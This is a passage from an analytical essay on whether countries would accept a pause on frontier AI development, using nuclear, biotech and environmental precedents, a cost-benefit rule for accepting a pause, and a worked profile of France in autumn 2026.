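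These effects are easy to count twice. If a good poll already shows how much danger a country's people see in AI, their memory of a nuclear accident adds nothing to the estimate of C. History is more useful when no direct measure exists, or when judging whether a current view is likely to last.

### Sociotechnical imaginaries

*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" to explain why countries respond differently to the same technology. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy* (Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling), an earlier proposal for research on the United States, South Korea and Germany, had defined them as "imagined forms of social life and social order" built around scientific and technological projects. An imaginary in this sense is a widely shared picture of the society that a technology will help to create.

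Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run away and had to be contained. The South Korean government promoted "atoms for development", the idea that reactors would make a poor country rich. In 1972 its military ruler, Park Chung Hee, wrote the promotion of science and technology for economic growth into the constitution. Liability law reflected the same priorities. In 1975 South Korea capped liability for a nuclear accident at the equivalent of $6.2 million, and after two increases the cap was still far below the American total of $10 billion.

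The United States and South Korea responded differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades, while South Korea kept building them and eventually exported them.

Besides the imaginaries, economic and political conditions could also explain the difference between the two countries. American reactor orders had collapsed before 1979 because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities expected. South Korea was poorer than the United States, had little fuel of its own, and was a dictatorship until 1987. Imaginaries can also change. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in announced that South Korea would phase out nuclear power, and his successor reversed the policy in 2022.

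For AI, the corresponding evidence is whether officials describe it mainly as a danger for the state to contain or as a means of national development. A rater should look for this in documents that predate the debate about a pause, because it would be circular to infer a government's view of AI from its current policy and then use that view to explain the policy.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

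The closest precedent for a pause between rivals is the halt in nuclear testing that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain began in 1958 without a treaty. They had carried out 231 atmospheric tests since 1953, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), and people around the world feared the fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. That summer, experts from both sides concluded in Geneva that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin.

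All three countries rushed to carry out more tests in September and October. The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the talks had started, and Eisenhower (1958) complained about this in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*.

The negotiators could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, later thought eight to ten would be enough, and by 1963 might have settled for five or six. The Soviet Union would not accept more than three. Some of the American caution came from new data, later found to be wrong, suggesting that underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Khrushchev explained in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A country that is behind may therefore refuse inspections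 to hide its weakness, even if it does not plan to cheat.

On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing and carried out more than 40 tests in two months. The United States followed with underground tests that September and atmospheric ones the next spring.

President Kennedy drew two lessons in his March 1962 address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962). He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium" because the Soviet Union had secretly prepared its tests for months while the talks continued. He also said that a free society could not keep its laboratories on standby, since the best scientists would not spend years preparing experiments that might never happen. In January 1963, he again ruled out an indefinite moratorium in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963).

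The story of a broken promise omits that the American pledge had already expired. *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959) announced that the pledge would lapse at the end of that year and that the United States would then be free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. The United States therefore refrained from testing for the last 20 months of the moratorium without having promised to. France, an American ally that had made no promise, began testing in February 1960. Kennedy's complaint about secret preparations was fair, but the moratorium also had no inspectors, no agreed length and no terms for renewal, and the armed forces on both sides wanted it to end.

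The treaty that the three countries signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It allowed underground tests, which became routine. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich finds the same pattern in nuclear inspections, where governments adopted the tools they could agree on, even when others would have been more foolproof. An AI agreement might similarly limit large, visible data centres and leave smaller ones alone.

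The 1958–61 halt in nuclear testing is a better guide to an early AI pause than the present halt, and a more discouraging one. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026) argues that the nuclear precedent doesn't apply, because a country can hardly hide a nuclear test but can hide AI development. Nuclear tests are hard to hide today, but in 1958 nobody was sure of detecting small underground explosions, so verifying a test ban was about as uncertain then as verifying an AI pause is now.

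The present halt in nuclear testing has lasted far longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, though a treaty banning all tests has never entered into force. The halt may be weakening. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting secret tests, which they deny. Still, an American official looking for a precedent could cite either the earlier moratorium, which collapsed in under three years, or the present one, which has held for about three decades.

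### Fukushima in Germany and China

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany and China both responded within a week with a temporary halt and a safety review, but the German halt became permanent and the Chinese one led to a bigger nuclear programme.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government suspended the seven oldest of the country's 17 reactors for three months and kept an eighth, already out of service, switched off. In August a new law closed those eight permanently and required the rest to close later. BASE's *After Fukushima*, a chronology from Germany's nuclear waste regulator, records that the safety review had found German plants highly robust. New evidence about German reactors therefore did not cause the exit. Chancellor Angela Merkel reasoned that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could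 not prevent such an accident, nobody could rely on preventing one. *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter 2013) adds that the governing parties feared heavy losses in imminent state elections.

Those fears were realistic because opponents of nuclear power had been organising for four decades. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl for nine months. The courts later upheld its licence, but the state government refused further permits and nobody finished the plant. The movement helped found the Greens, who entered parliament in 1983. Chernobyl then turned the Social Democrats against nuclear power, and in 2002 the two parties passed a law that gave each plant an average life of 32 years. Merkel's government extended those lives in December 2010, three months before Fukushima, and after the accident it only had to return to the 2002 law.

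The Conversation's *Why Germany ditched nuclear before coal* attributes Germany's anti-nuclear movement to distrust of technocrats, environmental fears and suspicion that civilian reactors would help spread nuclear weapons. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on what AI protesters could learn from other movements, puts the protests' influence on Germany's nuclear exit at 10% to 30%, but this estimate is little more than an educated guess.

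Germany went ahead with its nuclear exit despite the energy crisis that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *It is official* (Kędzierski, 2023) notes that the only change was to postpone the last shutdown from the end of 2022 to April 2023. A court found the original suspension of one plant unlawful, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay energy companies about €2.4 billion for their losses from the exit.

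China stopped approving new reactors on 16 March 2011. It inspected its existing plants and let construction continue on those that passed. It lifted the freeze in October 2012, with stricter safety standards and no new inland plants for the time being. It now has more reactors under construction than any other country.

The announced length of a halt was therefore a poor guide to how long it lasted. Germany's three-month suspension became permanent because the country already had a party, a movement and an old law that could be used to extend it. China had none of these. Opponents of AI have nothing comparable yet, so a serious AI accident in the near future might lead to only a short safety halt in most countries, including Germany.

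### Crops, viruses and embryos

People often cite Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops as evidence that Europeans are more cautious than Americans. In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration decided to treat most genetically modified foods like any other food. The European Union had no law against genetically modified crops, but it approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004 because several governments blocked each approval.

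In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected humans. The first American shipments of genetically modified soya arrived that autumn. The timing mattered because consumers had just learned not to trust official statements about food, even though the soya had nothing to do with the cattle disease. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, attributes the difference between European and American regulation to changes in the politics of risk in Europe, since the technology was identical.

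David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* shows that this difference is recent. Between 1960 and 1990, American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than European ones, but since about 1990 European rules have generally been stricter. A rater who treated caution as part of the American character in 1985 would have been wrong ten years later. Several American states nevertheless adopted rules similar to Europe's (Scholars Strategy Network, 2013).

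Even the broad pattern may partly reflect which examples were chosen. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All*, objected that people were judging whole regulatory systems by a few cases. Two years later, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues listed almost 3,000 risks and compared the rules for a random sample of 100. They found no significant difference in overall strictness between Europe and the United States from 1970 to 2004, and only a modest shift towards greater European caution after 1990. For most purposes, that result deserves more weight than the case of genetically modified crops.

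Genetically modified crops still show that a country can restrict production without restricting use. European countries grow very few of them but import large quantities of modified soya for animal feed. A country could similarly forbid frontier training at home and go on buying foreign models.

The American pause on gain-of-function research shows what a government can do when it funds the work. This research gives microbes new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In 2011 two laboratories reported making a bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, and in 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the government stopped funding such work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted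 ten of them. In December 2017 the government resumed funding, with an extra review for the most dangerous proposals.

The pause worked quickly because the researchers depended on federal grants, but it didn't bind anyone with private funding. Private investors pay for nearly all frontier AI in the United States, so the federal government can't stop that work by withholding funds.

China's response to the first gene-edited babies was also quick. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Within days the government ordered him to stop, and a year later a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Guidelines had prohibited such experiments since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. A law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

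He Jiankui's work had embarrassed the government, and China gave up nothing it wanted by banning it. Other gene-editing research continued. This case and the reactor freeze suggest that the Chinese government can halt a specific activity quickly after a shock, but it did not risk falling behind a rival by stopping in either case.

### When the lesson is to catch up

Chinese officials and schoolbooks call the period from the start of the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949 a century of humiliation. During it, industrial powers with better ships and guns defeated China and took parts of its territory. The lesson, in a common saying, is that a country that falls behind will take a beating. In a 2014 speech to scientists, Xi Jinping said he often wondered why Chinese science had gradually fallen behind from the late Ming and early Qing dynasties, around the 17th century.

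This story should raise W, because in it losing a technological race leads to losing independence. It probably matters most for technologies that could change the balance of power. That would explain how the same government could freeze reactor approvals for 19 months without much difficulty, since no country was going to defeat China by building reactors faster.

India's experience concerns access to nuclear technology. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The countries that exported nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and most of them stopped selling to India. By 2008 India was so short of uranium that its reactors were running at about half capacity. That September the group made an exception to allow sales to India, which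 kept its weapons.

The United States also refused in the 1980s to sell India the supercomputer it wanted, because it feared that weapons designers would use it. India set up its own computing centre in 1988 and completed a supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. Indians often cite this as proof that a country should build what others won't sell it.

A government with these memories might see an agreement that offered AI chips in exchange for inspections as another club run by countries that already have what they want. But India's decades of exclusion from nuclear trade ended when it separated its civilian reactors from its military ones and opened the civilian ones to international inspectors. India might therefore accept similar inspections for AI if it had helped to write the rules.

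### Countries that gave up nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. President F. W. de Klerk decided in 1989 to dismantle its six bombs, although the country kept its highly enriched uranium. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, revealed in 1993 that the bombs had existed, and let international inspectors check the records. The bombs had lost their purpose by 1989, because the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, and many observers suspect that he didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress.

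Kazakhstan inherited about 1,400 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The Soviet Union had also conducted 456 nuclear tests there, which exposed many residents to radiation. A mass movement against testing began in 1989, and President Nursultan Nazarbayev closed the test site in August 1991. The last warheads went to Russia in 1995. Moscow had controlled their launch codes throughout, so Kazakhstan probably could not have used the weapons it gave up. *Efficacy of AI Activism* puts the influence of protest on this decision at 5% to 15%, lower than for the German exit.

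Both countries have since gained diplomatic standing from their decisions. Kazakhstan persuaded the United Nations to make 29 August, the anniversary of the site's closure, the International Day against Nuclear Tests. This experience makes it plausible that such countries would support an international body for AI. Both countries signed declarations on AI in autumn 2026.

This history does not show that either country would halt a frontier AI project of its own. Neither has one, so signing required them to give up nothing. The weapons they surrendered earned them no money, while a frontier AI system could be the most profitable thing a country owns. And neither was racing a neighbour that might have built more bombs while they disarmed.

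Giving up weapons can also teach a country that restraint is dangerous. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A government that compares Ukraine with Kazakhstan might conclude that the outcome of disarming depends on a country's neighbour, which makes past disarmament a poor predictor of willingness to pause AI.

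### Picking history to fit

Most countries have enough history to support almost any prediction. The table shows what an analyst could claim about the United States. In one example, the United States banned most spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, years before an international treaty did.

| American precedent | Possible claim about AI |
|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Americans will refuse a pause without inspectors |
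| Halt to nuclear tests since 1992 | Americans can keep up voluntary restraint for decades |
| Ban on most CFC spray cans, 1978 | Americans will act before other countries do |
| Genetically modified foods since 1992 | Americans want proof of harm before they impose limits |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | Americans will pause dangerous research after a scare |

Suppose a country has six such precedents and each is equally likely to point towards restraint or against it. The chance that at least one supports a given conclusion is 63 in 64, or about 98%. An analyst who knows the country's position on AI and then searches for a precedent that fits will therefore nearly always find one, even if history had no influence on that position.

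*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but held back from, including geoengineering and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Such cases alone show that restraint is possible but not what causes it, since that would require comparing them with cases where people went ahead.

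In November 2023, industrial interests predicted Germany's and France's positions on the European Union's AI Act better than nuclear history did. Germany had closed its reactors, while France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, which might suggest that Germany would be more cautious about AI. But both countries, together with Italy, opposed binding rules for the most general AI models and proposed that companies regulate themselves. Germany wanted to protect Aleph Alpha and France wanted to protect Mistral, both promising AI companies.

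Five rules make this kind of error less likely.

1. Choose the precedents before looking at the country's position on AI, and use the same list of technologies for every country. A reasonable list would be nuclear power, nuclear weapons, modified crops, human gene editing and any technology that other countries have refused to supply. Include the cases where nothing happened.
2. Say how each precedent is supposed to work and in which direction. "India's exclusion from nuclear trade makes it less willing to trade inspections for chips" is a claim that someone could test. "India has a complicated history with technology" is not.
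3. Prefer precedents that share the features that matter for a pause: a rival that could overtake, large commercial profits, and violations that are hard to detect. The test moratorium had the first and the last. The gene-editing ban had none of them.
4. Name in advance a case that would count against the claim. If Germany's nuclear exit reflects a general caution about technology, Germany should also be stricter than France about technologies that never had a protest movement. The dispute over the AI Act counts against that.
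5. Ask a second person to rate the precedents without knowing the country's position on AI. If the two raters disagree about the direction, leave history out of the prediction for that country.

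## Combining the factors into a country profile

A country may fear losing control of AI and still host a profitable laboratory, or it may have a leader who wants a pause and a legislature that would reject one. Predicting such a country's position requires a way to weigh the four factors against each other. Researchers have tried to do this for pollution treaties and nuclear weapons, with mixed success.

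### A grid of vulnerability and cost

The simplest method comes from environmental diplomacy. In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) summarise an explanation they first published in 1994, which predicts how strict a treaty a country will want from how badly the pollution harms it and how much it would cost to cut. They rate each factor as high or low, which gives four types of country. The last column of the table adapts these types to AI, replacing harm with fear of losing control and the cost of cutting pollution with the cost of halting development.

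| Type | Harm from pollution | Cost of cutting it | Expected position | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | High | Low | Demands strict rules | Worried, with no frontier laboratory |
| Intermediate | High | High | Between pusher and dragger | Worried, with a frontier laboratory |
| Bystander | Low | Low | Between pusher and dragger | Unworried, with no frontier laboratory |
| Dragger | Low | High | Resists strict rules | Unworried, with a frontier laboratory |

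Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the grid on two treaties of the 1980s. Its predictions largely held for the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. For an agreement to cut the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain, only the pushers behaved as expected, and most countries in the other groups did little. Ian Rowlands later applied the same approach to climate policy and found that 11 of 24 countries acted as predicted. This is weak support, because random guessing among his three categories of behaviour would have got eight right on average, and 11 or more about one time in seven.

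A country's position in the grid can change. West Germany's policy on acid rain changed in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests were damaged. An AI accident could similarly turn a dragger into an intermediate, even if the danger had not grown. Cheaper substitutes also made countries more willing to protect the ozone layer, and countries that hoped to sell cleaner technology favoured stricter rules. A country whose companies make monitoring equipment for data centres might support AI inspections for the same reason.

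For AI, the grid has two serious weaknesses. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warn that it becomes less reliable when countries differ little in vulnerability or cost. AI that escaped human control would threaten every country, so countries differ mostly in how vulnerable they think they are. The grid also leaves out rivalry. A country that cuts its sulphur emissions while its neighbour doesn't may face higher electricity bills and dirty air, but not military defeat. The grid therefore suits countries outside the AI race better than those in it.

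Individual leaders can also override both variables. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta cite Kawashima's interviews on climate policy in five industrialised countries. In the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, political leaders had pushed for emission cuts regardless of the evidence on damage or cost. Japan's government also wanted an active international role.

### Three explanations for the bomb

Governments may want a dangerous technology for reasons that have little to do with defence. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) compares three explanations. In the security model, a state builds the bomb because a rival threatens it and it can't rely on an ally. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians promote the bomb for their own purposes. In the norms model, leaders believe that great or modern countries have the bomb, or that respectable countries give it up.

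Sagan thinks domestic politics explains India's 1974 nuclear test better than the Chinese threat does, though he accepts that nobody knows why Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved it. China had tested in 1964, but India waited ten years, and its defence minister learned of the final decision only ten days before the explosion. Gandhi's government was facing riots and a rail strike, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test.

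Sagan thinks France built the bomb more because its leaders believed nuclear weapons would keep it a great power than because of the Suez crisis of 1956, which is the usual explanation. In that crisis, American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt, but France had already started secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955. Seven other European countries that could have built a bomb, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden, faced a similar Soviet threat and did not build one.

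Governments could have the same three motives for developing frontier AI, and each calls for a different offer in negotiations. Inspections may reassure a government that fears its rival, while compensation may satisfy one that wants to protect its companies. A government that wants status may care most about a seat on the new organisation's council. Sagan warns that policies aimed at one motive can strengthen another. An American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons makes them feel safer, but also suggests that great powers need such weapons. A pause that let the leading states keep their best AI systems might similarly turn those systems into status symbols.

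Sagan also criticises scholars who start from a nuclear decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. He instead checks when each decision was made and who took part. An observer can do the same with AI by checking whether a government funded its national laboratory before or after a rival's breakthrough, and whether the defence ministry or the economics ministry argued for the funding.

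However, the three models don't predict which motive will dominate. Sagan concludes that each explains some cases well and others poorly. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* argues that security concerns influence domestic politics and norms. If so, an analyst who scores the three motives separately will count the same threat more than once.

### Opportunity and willingness

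In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke statistically analyzed yearly data on countries from 1939 to 1992. They separated opportunity (the means to build a bomb) from willingness (the reasons to want one). They measured technical opportunity by counting how many of seven requirements a country met, such as uranium deposits, nuclear engineers and enough electricity. Their measures of willingness included threats from rivals, protection by a nuclear-armed ally and unrest at home.

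One study of nuclear proliferation analysed weapons programmes and finished weapons separately, because only a state with a programme can get a weapon. Security threats and technical capability helped to explain which states had programmes, while security threats, economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which had weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to have programmes, but the treaty did not appear to reduce proliferation worldwide. One possible reason is that the states that found it easiest to sign were those that didn't want a bomb anyway, and the same problem arises when interpreting declarations on AI.

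The most useful part of this approach for AI is that it distinguishes restraint from inability. A rating on the six-step scale does the same by including a separate entry for frontier development.

The nuclear statistics can't be applied to AI. Jo and Gartzke could estimate the importance of each factor because some states had built bombs and others hadn't. No state has yet banned frontier training, so the same comparison isn't possible. In a later review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Sagan warned that even the records of which states started and abandoned nuclear weapons programmes may be inaccurate or incomplete, and that researchers still lacked robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power affects the spread of weapons, after decades of experience with both.

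### A rule for accepting a pause

The rule below is an illustrative synthesis of the race models and these three approaches, and nobody has tested it. A state accepts a pause when

rC > b + xW + d

The left side is the benefit of the pause, where r is how much the pause reduces the probability of catastrophe and C is the loss from that catastrophe. The right side adds up the losses from pausing, where b is the benefit of better AI that the state would forgo, x is the chance that a rival cheats and wins, W is the winner's advantage, and d is the domestic loss. All losses are in the units of the race model, where a safe win is worth 1.

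A country's capability position mainly affects b and x, since a leader gives up more by pausing and a close rival is more likely to win by cheating. National power affects W, and it lowers x if the state can detect and punish violations. Domestic institutions determine d. History shapes what officials believe about the other terms, especially x and C.

Suppose a pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points (r = 0.10), and let C = 5, b = 0.10, x = 0.30, W = 1 and d = 0.05. The benefit is 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 and the cost is 0.10 + (0.30 × 1) + 0.05 = 0.45, so the state accepts the pause. If x rises to 0.40, the cost becomes 0.55 and the state refuses. The benefit and cost are equal when x is 0.35. In this example, a small change in trust matters more than removing the entire domestic cost would.

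Cheating also reduces the benefit of a pause, because it brings back some of the danger. Suppose a pause would cut the risk by 14.3 percentage points if everyone kept it, and cheating would cancel the whole reduction. When x is 0.30, r is the same 0.10 as before. When x is 0.40, r falls to about 0.086 and the benefit falls to 0.43, which makes the state's refusal much firmer. Better inspections would therefore both lower the cost of a pause and raise its benefit.

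The rule can also distinguish a state that would pause only with its rival from one that would pause alone. If the state pauses alone, x becomes the chance that the rival wins by racing openly, which is presumably higher. If x were 0.60 and nothing else changed, the state's loss from pausing would be 0.75, and C would have to exceed 7.5 before the state would pause. In practice, r would probably fall because the rival would still be taking risks, and C would then have to be even higher.

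The rule simplifies a lot. A state that expected to lose the race anyway should count only the extra chance of losing that a pause creates, which would make x smaller. The domestic cost is also hard to compare with the other terms, because it falls largely on the leader, while they describe the whole country. A president facing an election might refuse a pause because of political damage that hardly matters to anyone else.

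The biggest difficulty is that nobody can measure these numbers precisely. If we know only that r is between 0.05 and 0.15 and that C is between 2 and 8, the benefit could be anything from 0.10 to 1.20. With a cost of 0.45, the state might decide either way. The rule is more useful for finding which term would have to change, and by how much, than for predicting a yes or no.

### Costs that add up and obstacles that block

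Some obstacles can block a pause however much a state fears catastrophe. The rule misses these because it adds drawbacks together, which lets enough fear outweigh any of them. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The next year, the Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted developing countries, but never submitted it to the Senate. America's wealth, scientific expertise and sympathetic president couldn't make up for the missing votes, although someone adding up those factors might have predicted that the country would join.

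Hovi, Sprinz and Bang interviewed 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers about why the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. One possible explanation was that other delegations mistakenly thought the Senate was bluffing. The interviewees gave more support to the explanation that the Clinton administration had given up on winning Senate approval and wanted an agreement that made it look good on climate. A leader who expects to be blocked at home can likewise sign an ambitious pause to look good, and a rating based on the signature alone would then be too high.

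Researchers who study nuclear weapons have also treated some factors as necessary. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs argue that a state acquires the bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. Willingness requires a grave threat and the lack of an ally that reliably protects against it. On this view, a state with a dangerous neighbour and a dependable ally won't build a bomb, even if it has the technical ability.

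The method of combining the factors can reverse a ranking. Suppose an observer rates two countries from 0 to 3 on each of the four factors, with higher numbers favouring a pause. Country A gets 3, 3, 3 and 0, and country B gets 2 on all four. A has the higher total, 9 to 8. But if a country must score at least 1 on every factor to join a pause, only B can.

Adding up scores is misleading when a low score reflects a real barrier, such as a legislature that won't ratify. But if every factor is treated as necessary, a single rating mistake can make a willing country look unwilling. If a country meets all four conditions, and an observer has a 90% chance of rating each one correctly, the observer will get all four right only about 66% of the time. Treating every factor as necessary is also misleading when negotiators can compensate for a weakness. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note that payments from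 richer countries can change what poorer ones want from an environmental treaty, and offering a share of computing power might do the same for a pause.

A factor is therefore best treated as necessary only if no realistic offer could make up for its absence before the pause was due to start. Even then, the obstacle may depend on the terms of the agreement. The US Senate objected to a climate treaty that exempted developing countries, so a treaty without the exemption might have had a chance. A legislature that rejects a pause without inspections in China might approve one that includes them.

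### How to build a profile

As with the choice of historical precedents, an observer should rate a country before looking at its behaviour.

1. **Specify the pause.** Write down the limit, the length, the other members, the inspections and the terms for leaving. A country might accept a two-year halt at the present frontier and refuse a ten-year limit that would also stop its own smaller developers.
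2. **Fix the date.** Use only evidence that was available by then. Because positions change, a profile without a date can't be wrong.
3. **Rate the factors with evidence.** For each factor, give a range and the evidence behind it, and say whether a low rating would block the pause or only make it more costly. Mark any fact that supports two ratings, such as an alliance that lowers both W and x, so that it isn't counted twice by accident.
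4. **Predict a step on the six-step scale.** Say what the country would sign, fund or forbid at that step and by when. Record separately whether it has any frontier development to stop.
5. **Check behaviour.** Compare the prediction with votes, laws and budgets from after the date, and record misses as well as hits. If the prediction fails, keep the original ratings and write a new profile with a new date.

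The checks also need to compare the profiles' accuracy with that of a simple guess. If 15 of 20 countries turn out to be at step 1, someone who knew nothing about them and guessed step 1 for each would be right 75% of the time. Profiles that got 14 right, or 70%, would do worse than that.

A country profile should rate compliance separately from signing. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta extended their grid to cover compliance after a treaty is signed, and they expect draggers that sign to comply little or not at all, and pushers to comply fully or do more than the treaty requires. A country that would sign a pause under pressure should therefore be rated less likely to comply than to sign.

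### France in autumn 2026

France seemed to change its position within seven weeks. On 21 September 2026, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a call for human control of frontier AI, backed by the leaders of more than 20 countries. The list of backers as first published included Germany, Spain and the Netherlands but not France, as Le Monde Informatique reported two days later in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. France signed it along with five other countries and ten companies, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

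The profile below uses facts available on 20 September. In the pause considered here, the United States and China would both halt frontier AI development, with a common limit on training that would also apply to France.

| Factor | Evidence | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capability position | Its main developer, Mistral, is behind the American leaders | A halt at the frontier would cost France little, but a low limit could stop Mistral |
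| National power | It has its own nuclear weapons but relies on foreign frontier models | Less fear of military defeat, and a strong interest in independence |
| Domestic institutions | The president can sign a declaration without a vote, but can't run again in 2027 | Signing is easy, but a successor could change course |
| Historical experience | It built the bomb partly for status, and in 2023 it resisted binding EU rules that would have affected Mistral | It wants a leading role and protects its own developers |

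These ratings suggest that France would support an international body that could act at capability thresholds (step 2) if the limit were well above anything Mistral trains. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, France would probably accept only safety rules (step 1). In either case, it would have had little reason to refuse the September declaration, which didn't require anyone to stop training, so the profile fails to predict France's absence. The profile is also only a demonstration of the method, since anyone writing it now knows what France did next.

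None of the four factors (developers, weapons, constitution and history) changed noticeably in France between September and November, so something else must explain the difference.

Macron is unlikely to have turned against international oversight in principle. The September declaration proposed that governments consider an international oversight mechanism, and four days later, on 25 September, he called for an "international organisation" for AI, speaking alongside Pope Leo XIV. Noovo Info's *IA* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, quotes him warning that the most capable models could end up in a few hands and that people could lose control of them. Le Monde Informatique had also cautioned that not signing the declaration was different from opposing it, and the minister responsible for AI had not commented.

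Macron may have preferred to lead his own initiative. That would fit Sagan's account of the French bomb, and it resembles Kawashima's finding that Japan wanted an active role in climate talks. But a government that cared only about credit would probably have left the Finnish text out of its own declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) mentions it among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. The explanation is plausible, but analysts can easily come up with this kind of story after the event.

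Support from AI companies may also have made a difference. Mistral signed the Paris Call, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so Macron could support it without appearing to burden France's best-known AI company. The declaration commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks, but it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that it was too weak. Macron was also unlikely to face domestic opposition. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the left-wing presidential candidate, praised his call for a world authority, and the Socialist leader Olivier Faure proposed a public agency to test AI systems before release.

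The small stakes of both declarations may explain more than any of these. Suppose signing one reduces the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, so r is 0.001. With C at 5, the benefit is only 0.005. If b and x are both 0, a d of 0.01 is enough to keep a government from signing, and an awkward sentence, a late invitation or a wish to host the next meeting could easily produce a d that large. The four factors describe what a country stands to gain or lose from a real pause, so they are poor predictors of which countries will sign texts that hardly change anything.

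France's spending plans are a better indication of whether it would restrain its own AI development. On 2 December, the Élysée, the president's office, published its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026) and announced EFAI, a public-private programme for research into "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under European control. The next day, Macron asked governments and companies to invest more in AI to compete with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l’Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026). Eight European groups joined forces at the same Paris summit to "win the AI race", in the words of Euronews' *Sommet des Tech Creators à Paris* (2026).

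France can consistently want both safety rules and a stronger AI industry, and the Paris Call supports innovation and wider use of AI. As of early December 2026, the best rating for France is step 1, with Macron's September speech as weak evidence for step 2. To confirm step 2, France would have to sign a text that gave an international body the power to act at capability thresholds. A condition in EFAI's funding that stopped its training runs at an agreed limit would be even stronger evidence, because France would be restricting a project it was paying for.

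## The United States and China

Almost all frontier AI work happens in the United States and China, so any pause has to stop work in both. In autumn 2026 the American government refused to slow its companies down. The Chinese government attacked the best-known proposal for a slowdown but never ruled out all pauses.

### Two profiles for 11 September 2026

The profiles below use facts available on the day before Amodei published his first essay, although, as with France, they are written with knowledge of what happened next. They consider a one-year pause in which both countries stop training anything stronger than their best existing models and admit each other's inspectors to large data centres. Either country can leave with four months' notice. American controls on chip exports to China stay in place, as Amodei wants.

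| Factor | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
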